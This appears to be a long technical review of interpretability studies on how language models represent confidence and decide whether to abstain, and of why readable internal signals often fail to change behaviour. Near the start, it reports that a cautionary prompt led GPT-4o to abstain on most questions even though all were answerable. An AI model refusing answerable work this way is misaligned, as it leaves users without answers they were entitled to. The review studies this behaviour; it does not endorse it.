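GPT-4o answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have one. GPT-4o then answered 30.0 percent of the questions correctly and 13.4 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1 percent. Assuming its answers would otherwise have matched those from phase 1, it would have answered about 60 percent of the remaining questions correctly, so its abstentions were not very selective.

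Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to these choices, with a slope of about −4.87 and a midpoint of about 77 percent confidence. The policy temperature is 1/4.87, or about 20 percentage points. At 50 percent confidence, the curve gives

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.87 × (0.77 − 0.50))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.31)) ≈ 0.79

and at 90 percent confidence it gives

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.87 × (0.77 − 0.90))) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.63)) ≈ 0.35

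GPT-4o would therefore still decline about a third of the questions on which it is 90 percent confident.

The midpoint is less certain than the slope. The 77 percent figure matches the published coefficients for a fit that includes other predictors, but the fit with confidence alone puts the midpoint at 56 percent (2.746/4.871). The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-4o declined most questions. The model's calibration error was small, so its average calibrated confidence must be close to its accuracy of 64 percent, and with a midpoint of 56 percent it would have answered most questions.

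The other predictors were the question's difficulty (GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled), how closely retrieved Wikipedia text matched the question, and features of the question's meaning and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it left a lot unexplained. The pseudo-R² was 0.106 with confidence alone and 0.139 with all the predictors, where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect.

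### Steering Gemma 3 27B

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that the model uses confidence, so the researchers intervened on Gemma's activity in phase 3. They built a steering vector as follows:

- Take phase 2 questions that the model answered correctly.
- For each, subtract the probability of abstaining from the probability of the top answer to get a margin.
- Choose 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, balanced for which option the model picked.
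- Average the activity at the last token of the prompt in each group, and subtract the small-margin average from the large-margin one.

They then added this vector, or its reverse, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

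These vectors were far shorter than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used. Pushing in opposite directions also had opposite effects, roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the results. However, the study reports no comparison with random vectors of equal length, and no check on whether the vector directly changes the logit of "5", the token for abstaining.

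Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2 percent under the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7 percent under the strongest high-confidence one. These figures imply that Gemma got about 51 percent of the additional questions it answered under the high-confidence push right. The low-confidence push therefore made Gemma abstain on questions that were only slightly harder than those it still answered, as a threshold on a weak confidence signal would.

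It is also unclear what the vector represents, because it combines two differences between the groups. In the large-margin group, the model supported its top answer more strongly and was further from abstaining. The top answer had an average probability of 64 percent and abstaining had 12 percent, compared with 29 and 27 percent in the small-margin group. The top answer's share of the total probability of the four answers was about 73 percent in the large-margin group and 40 percent in the small-margin group.

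Kumaran and colleagues chose phase 2 activity because they wanted the confidence representation that the model uses when it can abstain. A phase 1 vector would have been less likely to include a tendency to abstain.

### What the mediation analysis counts as confidence

To find out whether steering worked by changing confidence or policy, the researchers ran a mediation analysis. They report that 67.1 percent of the total effect passed through confidence and 26.2 percent through policy. Their measure of the change in confidence was

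confidence shift = change in top answer's probability − change in probability of abstaining

The confidence shift is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the probability of abstaining exceeded that of the top answer. The confidence shift is the change in the gap between these two probabilities, and the sign of that gap after steering determines whether Gemma answers or abstains.

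In the warning example, the confidence shift is −13.3 − 25, or about −38 percentage points. In the mediation analysis, this would count as a large loss of confidence, although the warning changed only the model's readiness to abstain. A vector that only promoted the token "5" would also appear to work through confidence. The 67.1 percent figure therefore shows that steering changed the model's choices by changing the probabilities that determine them, which any successful steering vector must do.

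The policy measure compares how often the model abstains at a given probability for its top answer, with and without steering. A greater readiness to abstain lowers that probability, so part of a policy change will look like lower confidence, and the 26.2 percent figure may be too low.

The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because they sum to 132 percent when we include the direct effect of steering, outside both routes, which equals 39 percent of the total effect. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects in a logistic model don't add up exactly. They also repeated the analysis with a control for difficulty and found a similar percentage through confidence, 71.0, but this control does not address the overlap with the outcome.

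A fairer measure would be the top answer's share among the four real answers, which the researchers already calculated to compare confidence between phases. If steering changed that share and abstention changed in response, the case for confidence would be much stronger. Phase 3 shows that behaviour depends on something in this activity, but that could be an inclination to abstain rather than confidence.

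### Changing the threshold by instruction

In phase 4, the researchers tried to change the policy directly. They told each model to privately rate the probability that its answer was correct, to give the answer if the rating was above a stated percentage, and otherwise to output "5". The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In GPT-4o, adding phase 1 confidence to a fit that used only the threshold increased the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24, and confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on less than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100 percent.

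From the fitted curves, they calculated the instructed threshold at which a model with confidence C abstains half the time. Leaving out a term for difficulty, it is

T₅₀ = scale × C + shift

with everything in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. For GPT-4o at 80 percent confidence, T₅₀ is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46 percent. It therefore declines half of such questions when told to abstain only if its confidence is below 46 percent.

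| Model | Scale | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 31.0 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 16.6 |

Kumaran and colleagues interpret a scale above 1 as a sign that a model gives its own confidence more weight than the instruction, and suggest that the models may penalize errors and unnecessary abstentions differently. They single out DeepSeek as close to the ideal, but that may depend on the missing difficulty term. If they coded difficulty as in phase 2, DeepSeek's T₅₀ would be about 20 points higher on questions of average difficulty.

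The weights could also mean that GPT-4o follows the instruction perfectly but has an internal confidence of only 46 percent when the calibrated measure gives 80. The formula fits equally well whether the model's policy is distorted or its internal confidence differs from the researchers' measure of it. The same problem arose with Nelson and Narens's students, and fitting a curve does not remove it.

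The study concludes that instructed thresholds change the model's policy for abstaining but leave its underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Phase 4 doesn't test whether confidence stays unchanged, because the researchers used confidence measured in phase 1, before the model had seen any threshold. Phase 1 confidence continued to predict abstention at every threshold, but it would also do so if a strict threshold lowered the model's internal confidence by the same amount on every question.

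The two-stage model describes the behaviour well, but a single computation that combines evidence and threshold, as in Zhang and colleagues' small network with a safe option, might also do so. Researchers could test the two-stage model directly by training a probe for confidence on phase 1 activity and checking whether its reading in phase 4 stays the same when the threshold for a question rises from 20 to 90 percent.

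### Calibrated and verbal confidence

The researchers also measured verbal confidence by showing each model its phase 1 answer in a separate run and having it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbal and calibrated confidence were weakly to moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). The table compares how well the two measures identify correct answers and predict abstention in phase 2. The last three columns give the pseudo-R² of fits that also include difficulty and the other control variables.

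| Model | AUROC for correctness, verbal | AUROC for correctness, calibrated | Fit to abstention, verbal | Fit to abstention, calibrated | Fit to abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

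Verbal confidence is much worse than calibrated confidence at identifying correct answers, yet about as good at predicting abstention. This suggests that the model has two signals, because if both measures were noisy readings of the same estimate, the noisier one should be worse at both tasks. Each measure also improves the prediction of abstention when added to the other, but that alone would not show two signals, since two readings of the same estimate with independent errors would also predict abstention better together than either does alone.

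Kumaran and colleagues treat calibrated confidence as a first-order signal and verbal confidence as closer to a second-order one, because the model has to evaluate an answer it has already given. They say their results fit this interpretation but do not establish it. However, they obtained verbal confidence by asking the model for it, and Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that language models may not form a second-order evaluation unless a prompt tells them to.

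### One internal state behind both measures

To test whether something like verbal confidence exists before anyone asks for it, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma's phase 1 activity at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the model responds. At layer 37, the probes accounted for 58 percent of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39 percent of the variation in verbal confidence. Adding the other confidence measure to the activity as a predictor improved the prediction by less than 0.3 percentage points. Activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither measure.

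The activity therefore contains information that the model later expresses as verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence and calibrated confidence are both incomplete readings of one richer internal representation. But the two measures could come from unrelated directions within the activity at that position, which consists of thousands of numbers. Calibrated confidence should be readable there anyway, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the same position.

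In later layers, the probes got better at reading calibrated confidence, reaching 74 percent at the final layer, but their performance on verbal confidence peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then declined. This suggests that the model draws its verbal confidence from an intermediate state and not from the final answer probabilities.

The same activity also predicted whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. Also controlling for the full distribution over the four answers reduced this only to 0.75. The activity therefore contained information about future abstention before the model had the option to abstain, and neither confidence measure captured it. The researchers did not determine what this information was, but it did not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right, because a probe for correctness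 did not improve the prediction.

They also caution that they tested only factual multiple-choice questions, which the models had to answer without written reasoning. They ran the steering, mediation and probing experiments on only one model. They consider it an open question whether the same stages exist in a model that can check its work and backtrack.

### Confidence that predicts commitment

The follow-up study *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extends the behavioural tests to models that reason before they answer. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate run. In a third run, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The first two prompts did not mention abstaining. The study covered eight model configurations, four of them with extended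 reasoning, and questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

Verbal confidence was a better predictor of whether a model answered or abstained than of whether its answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For calibrated confidence, the two AUROCs did not differ reliably.

That gap could arise even if verbal confidence were a perfect estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model abstains whenever it is below 0.5. Confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1.0, because the decision depends only on confidence. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, a gap of 0.17, because some answers at 70 percent confidence are wrong and some at 30 percent are right.

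Kumaran addresses this problem by removing from verbal confidence the part that a linear fit on calibrated confidence can predict. In the models without extended reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When he did the reverse, the remainder of calibrated confidence predicted both abstention (median 0.63) and correctness (median 0.69). He concludes that verbal confidence contains a component that is tied to commitment and independent of whether the answer is correct, and describes it as a readout of "commit-readiness".

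Flawed monitoring would produce the same pattern. Suppose familiar names in an answer raise both a model's verbal confidence and its likelihood of committing to that answer, but don't make the answer more likely to be right. Removing the evidence captured by calibrated confidence would then leave the effect of familiarity, which predicts commitment but not correctness. That remainder would still be part of the model's estimate of whether it is right, though a mistaken part. The analysis therefore separates the accurate part of verbal confidence from the inaccurate part, but it doesn't separate monitoring from control.

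### Whether stated confidence is already part of control

Recorded activity in Gemma 4 31B supports the idea of commit-readiness more directly. Kumaran recorded it immediately after the model's answer, before the model saw the prompt about committing. A linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The decision was much harder to predict at the end of the question, before the model had an answer to evaluate (AUROC 0.68).

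The trials formed two clusters when projected onto the decision direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7 percent of the trials, close to the 15.3 percent on which the model abstained. This suggests that the model has already decided whether to answer, but the evidence is convincing only if the clusters also appear in trials that the probe was not trained on. A probe with thousands of inputs can split 2,000 trials into two groups even when the labels are meaningless.

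The recorded state also cannot fully determine whether a model abstains. Models abstained less overall when the later prompt left out its warning to be careful, but activity recorded before that prompt is the same with or without the warning. Something later must therefore affect how readily the model abstains, and it could be a policy separate from the signal.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with a vector that avoids one weakness of the earlier experiment. He built it from activity recorded after answers with high and low verbal confidence, without any mention of abstaining. He then removed the part it shared with a similar vector for calibrated confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part of the calibrated vector not shared with the verbal one also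 changed abstention.

Since this vector comes from trials without an option to abstain, it is better evidence that a confidence-related state influences the decision. But if verbal confidence already reflects a readiness to commit, a vector built from it will too. The two measures were also harder to separate in Gemma 3, where their vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the most relevant layer, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. This is consistent with a largely shared internal state in Gemma 3, even though the two measures correlate weakly there.

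Raising the penalty for a wrong answer before a model states its confidence would help show what the stated confidence reflects. The penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, so if the stated probability fell as the penalty rose, it would partly reflect the model's policy for when to answer or abstain.

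## Why some readable signals do not change behaviour, and how training connects them

In Kumaran's experiments, steering Gemma's activity along a confidence-related vector changed how often it abstained. Other signals are at least as easy to read, but steering along them has little effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected false answers in models of several architectures and sizes, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of those answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for failures of medical language models.

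The gap between what a probe can read and what a model does sometimes comes partly from how each is measured. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model itself flagged only 45 percent of the hazardous ones. The 45 percent depends on the model's threshold for flagging a case, whereas AUROC does not depend on a threshold. A model could therefore rank the cases as well as the probe and still flag fewer than half of the hazards because its threshold is high. The probes also scored above 0.95 at every layer, so much of the difference between hazardous and benign cases may have been detectable from their wording.

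### Detecting an invented country without refusing

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tried to express the gap between detection and control as an angle. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. Yet a linear probe separated the two groups of questions perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and so did a readout of a single attention head in layer 9.

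The researchers then built two directions from the model's output matrix, one for detecting invented names and one for refusing to answer. The matrix has a row of weights for each token, and pushing the activity along a row raises that token's logit. For each direction, they averaged the rows for one group of tokens and subtracted the average for another group.

| Direction | Tokens promoted | Tokens suppressed |
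|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

These two directions had a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues also computed a detecting direction without choosing any tokens, by taking the difference in mean activity between the two groups of questions. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Ignoring sign, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

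The cosine between two directions is the fraction of a push along one that also moves the activity along the other. With a cosine of 0.12, adding a vector of length 15 along the detecting direction moves the activity only 0.12 × 15 = 1.8 along the refusal direction. Moving it by 15 would take a vector of length 15 / 0.12 = 125, but the activity in Gemma's last layers has a length of only about 70. This calculation covers only the direct effect, and later layers can turn a push in one direction into movement in another.

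Steering had mixed results. Pushing along the activity-based direction made the model refuse less, the opposite of what a user would want. The hand-picked detecting direction, at strength 15 in layers 20 to 25 of 26, cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent and caused no refusals on real questions. An autoencoder feature was active on 88 percent of invented names and on no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused.

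For comparison, the researchers studied a choice of output format. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma always wrapped its output in markers that display it as code. They computed a direction by subtracting the output weights for the code marker from those for the opening brace of plain JSON. Activity along this direction showed which format the model was about to use, and adding the direction at strength 3.5 removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

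The format result is less surprising given that the direction is the difference between the output weights of the two tokens the model chooses between. Measuring the activity along this direction amounts to measuring the gap between the two tokens' logits, and pushing the activity along it widens or reverses that gap. The direction therefore detects a decision about the output, unlike the probe for invented names, which detects a property of the question.

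### What the cosine measures

The choice of tokens could account for the figure of 0.12 by itself. "I" appears among the promoted tokens in both directions and "The" among the suppressed ones, while "It" has opposite roles. Suppose that all the rows of the output matrix had the same length and were at right angles to each other. The three shared tokens would then give

cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

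Each shared token contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 (negative for "It"), and the two directions have squared lengths of 0.4 and 0.5. Real rows do overlap, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the cosine reflects the lists more than anything the model has learned about ignorance. Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for models from three families and found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20. They take this consistency as evidence of a general property of language models, but reusing the lists would also tend to produce similar cosines.

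The detecting direction is also partly a direction for refusing, since an answer that begins with "Unfortunately" is often a refusal. In a small test with 20 questions about invented names, Gemma refused 60 percent without steering. It refused 85 percent when the researchers pushed along the detecting direction, and 80 percent, one answer fewer, when they pushed equally hard along the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detecting direction. If only the direct effect on the refusal direction mattered, pushing along the detecting direction should have had a far weaker effect.

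The researchers then rotated the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, which raised the cosine between them from 0.12 to about 0.37. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction increased refusals, compared with no steering, from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?". Gemma wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. These gains are useful, but they do not show that the rotation helped, because the researchers did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions.

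The perfect detection score also calls for caution. Names like Norlandia sound invented, and the length of a name's input vector, before any layer processes it, was enough to classify 83 percent of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues respond that the attention head in layer 9 also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This makes it less likely that the head merely detects fake-sounding names, although obscure names also tend to contain rarer tokens. The models were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

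Galeone and colleagues also tested whether the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions predicts which behaviours can be steered, and found that it does not. When they built a format-detecting direction from activity, it was almost at right angles to the direction that controls format, as it had been for invented names. Format had looked perfectly aligned only because they had used one vector for both. When they tested whether the controlling directions could also be used for detection, the format direction had an AUROC of about 1 and the refusal direction only about 0.7.

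### How a signal can act through a different direction

A two-number example shows why the angle is so uninformative. Suppose the activity is (s, r), where s is 1 for an unfamiliar name and 0 for a familiar one, and the model refuses when r is above 0.5. The detecting direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0.

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
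| No later layer uses s | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Never refuses |
| A later layer copies s into r | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Refuses unfamiliar names |

The signal is equally readable in both models, and the cosine is the same, but only the second model uses the signal. In that model, the refusal direction also detects unfamiliar names, the property that distinguished format from invented names in Galeone and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.2 1B may work like the second model. It refused every invented name although its cosine was only 0.20, so some information about the names must reach its refusals by a route that the cosine does not capture.

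The effects of steering and removal depend on where in the network researchers intervene. Adding 1 to s before the copying layer makes the second model refuse a familiar name, but adding it afterwards has no effect. Galeone and colleagues found that removing the detecting component at layer 25 left Gemma's predicted token essentially unchanged. This shows that the final step does not need that component, though an earlier layer could already have used it.

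This may explain why the entity-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found did steer refusals in the same chat model. Those features were in the middle layers, and the push was applied at positions that included the end of the name. Galeone and colleagues applied their hand-picked push in layers 20 to 25, which left few later layers for it to affect. Their push was also about a tenth as strong, relative to the length of the activity vector. However, the size of the push cannot explain why Ferrando and colleagues' ablation also reduced refusals.

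The two studies also defined ignorance differently. Ferrando and colleagues classified names by whether the model could state facts about them, and Galeone and colleagues by whether they exist. Running both sets of directions on the same questions, at the same layers and strengths, would show which of these differences matters.

### A badly placed yes-or-no threshold

A signal can also reach the output intact and leave every answer unchanged. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" to all of them. Yet a linear probe on its activity separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument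 absent from the probe's training data.

Most of this information was also in the output. The researchers subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" to get a margin, which ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above 0, and all 1,200 margins were. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0.

The best threshold was about 2.93. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.5. The model accepts both, but with a threshold of 2.93 it would accept only the valid one. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on forms of argument that the researchers had not used to choose it.

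| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUROC, output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only "yes" or "no" allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the larger models, the probe adds almost nothing to the margin. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one in free answers, but only because 113 of its responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Comparing the probe's score with those answers would have shown a large gap between what the model represents and what it does, but that gap would have had little to do with the model's judgement of validity.

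In terms of Kumaran and colleagues' two-stage model, the signal is good but the threshold is in the wrong place. The prompt can move that threshold. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples before each question, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82 percent. The margins ranked the conclusions about as accurately as before. This is fairly good evidence that the signal and the policy can be changed separately. However, the rankings with and without the examples had a correlation of 0.79, so the examples also changed the model's judgement of individual conclusions.

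The same pattern held across 90 combinations of models, wordings and answer labels. Accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But changing the threshold can't fix a margin that ranks the conclusions in the wrong order. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one arrangement, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Presumably the model had attached the letters to the wrong meanings.

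The probe partly detected implausible sentences, since it still reached an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed. But some of the signal does depend on the argument. On invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The researchers also built a task about following directions on a grid, in which the proposed answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. On long routes, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54. The small model had evidently not worked out the answer, so there was little for either method to recover.

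### A wrong count written in a late layer

In other cases, a later computation seems to override the signal. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Yet in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) predicted the true number from either model's activity with a linear probe. In the 1B model, the probe accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in that number from the first layer onwards.

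Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answers arose. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the most likely number was 12 until the feed-forward network in layer 14 of 16 changed it to 8. The same layer produced 8 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward network in layer 26 of 28 changed 10 to 14. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly, but the format of the list triggers a late block that overwrites it.

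The input format affects whether the models count correctly. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words, the larger Llama model gave the right answer, 10, and the contribution of layer 26 then favoured that answer over the wrong one. None of these separators helped the smaller model, but it counted ten copies of the digit 1 correctly.

The ablation results are less consistent. Removing the late block's usual contribution uncovers a roughly correct count in the larger model, but not in the smaller one. When Venkatesh set the output of layer 14 to zero in the smaller model, the answers for lists of 9, 10 and 11 stayed at 8, and those for lists of 12 and 15 changed from 8 to 16. In the larger model, Venkatesh replaced the output of layer 26 with its average on lists of different words. The answers for lists of 9, 10, 11 and 12 were then 9, 11, 11 and 13, so two were correct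 and two were too high by 1. For a list of 15, the answer was still 14.

It is also doubtful that the probe reads a count. Each additional apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detects only prompt length would do just as well. In the smaller model, the number that entered layer 14 was 12 regardless of list length, which suggests this model had not converted the information into an answer. Researchers could separate count from length by padding the lists with other words, so that prompts of equal length contain different numbers of apples.

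### Decoded beliefs and chosen actions

An agent has to combine information about its situation with a preference for some outcomes over others. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate how the model represented its position and whether it had the key. They then inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

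The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not choosing the best action for its decoded belief. Suppose the probe's output gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent is in cell A and 0.2 that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and moving left is worth the reverse. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

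Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes' estimate of its location became less precise. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

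That conclusion depends heavily on the estimated values. Before reasoning, the value model predicted only 29 percent of the agent's moves in new situations, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four moves. After reasoning, it predicted 45 percent. A value model that cannot predict the agent's moves will often rate them as mistakes, so a poor fit would produce a larger gap before reasoning even if the agent always acted on its beliefs. The less precise location estimate is also ambiguous, because the grid stays in the prompt and the model can look up its position there instead of keeping it in the activity that the probe reads.

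The researchers could predict from the last 12 tokens of reasoning how firmly the model had settled on an action. But adding a direction associated with a particular action to these tokens produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Even replacing the activity at all 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's action in only 21 percent of cases.

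Changing the text worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave the second decision's action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the first decision's action only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the action the model ranked second often switched the decision, though less often when the model was already confident.

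These results are consistent with each other if the decision depends on the whole text. The model has access to all its earlier reasoning when it acts, so an edit to 12 tokens leaves most copies of the decision in place. The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, which leaves hundreds of tokens that can encode it. The researchers caution that their failed edits do not show that the model ignores the decoded signal.

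### What training changes

Training can attach a response to a signal in two ways. Take a model that refuses with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h)), where h is its activity and w the refusal direction. Let y be 1 for questions it should refuse and 0 for the others. Each training step then makes these changes, apart from a constant that sets their size:

change in w = (y − p)h

desired change in h = (y − p)w

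The first change tilts the refusal direction towards the signal. If p starts at 0.5 and half the questions call for refusal, the average change in w is 0.25(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activities on questions to refuse and questions to answer. This is a constant times the difference in means from the table of readouts, so training easily picks up a signal that separates the two groups. In the second change, earlier layers learn to move the activity on unanswerable questions towards the existing refusal direction, as the layer that copied s into r did. Training a whole network makes both changes at once, and neither requires a new monitoring signal.

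Galeone and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version, which was also trained to follow instructions. The cosine between the detecting and refusal directions was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the chat model. They infer that this geometry comes from the first stage of training. More precisely, later training hardly changed the relation between the output weights of the 15 tokens in their lists.

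The activity did change, however. In the base model, questions about real things scored 23.2 higher along the detecting direction than questions about invented things. In the chat model, questions about invented things scored 49.8 higher. This looks like the second kind of change, in which the activity changes but the output weights don't. But since the direction promotes words such as "Unfortunately", part of the shift may just reflect that a chat model is more likely to begin a refusal.

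Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, give better evidence that training attaches a new response to an existing direction. They studied backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another, often with the word "Wait". Their models were Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They built a steering vector as follows:

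- Collect 300 reasoning texts from the reasoning model and have GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracks.
- Run the base model on the same texts and record its activity in layer 10.
- Average the activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtract the average over comparable positions throughout the texts.

Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, even though the vector came from the base model, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. A vector made in the same way from the reasoning model's activity gave the same results in both models, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74. Multiplying the base model's vector by the output weights showed that it did not directly promote "wait", so its effect must pass through later layers.

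The same push therefore affects the two models differently, though they differ only in later training. Ward and colleagues conclude that this training repurposed a direction that the base model already had. However, the result comes from one pair of models, and their measure counts particular words, so it would miss a base model that reconsidered without producing the word "wait".

It is less clear whether the direction carries a monitoring signal. When the researchers used it as a probe, it was active across much of the text and did not cleanly track where the model backtracked. The direction steers well but is a poor detector, the reverse of the perfect detector in Gemma. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did. Any disturbance in the model's activity may lead it to reconsider, much like one type of evolved network in Yamato and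 colleagues' earlier work. Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several cues that together trigger backtracking.

A model can fail to use a signal even before any training beyond the first stage. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered "yes" to almost every conclusion in Villuri and colleagues' task, and the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model already had a well-placed threshold. In this family, small models seem to have the misplaced threshold whether or not they have been trained to chat.

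### Training models to express uncertainty faithfully

Developers can also reward the connection directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how often they give the same answer. If a model names the same birthplace in 6 of 10 attempts, it should state a confidence of about 0.6, whether or not the birthplace is right. They call this faithful calibration, as opposed to matching confidence to accuracy.

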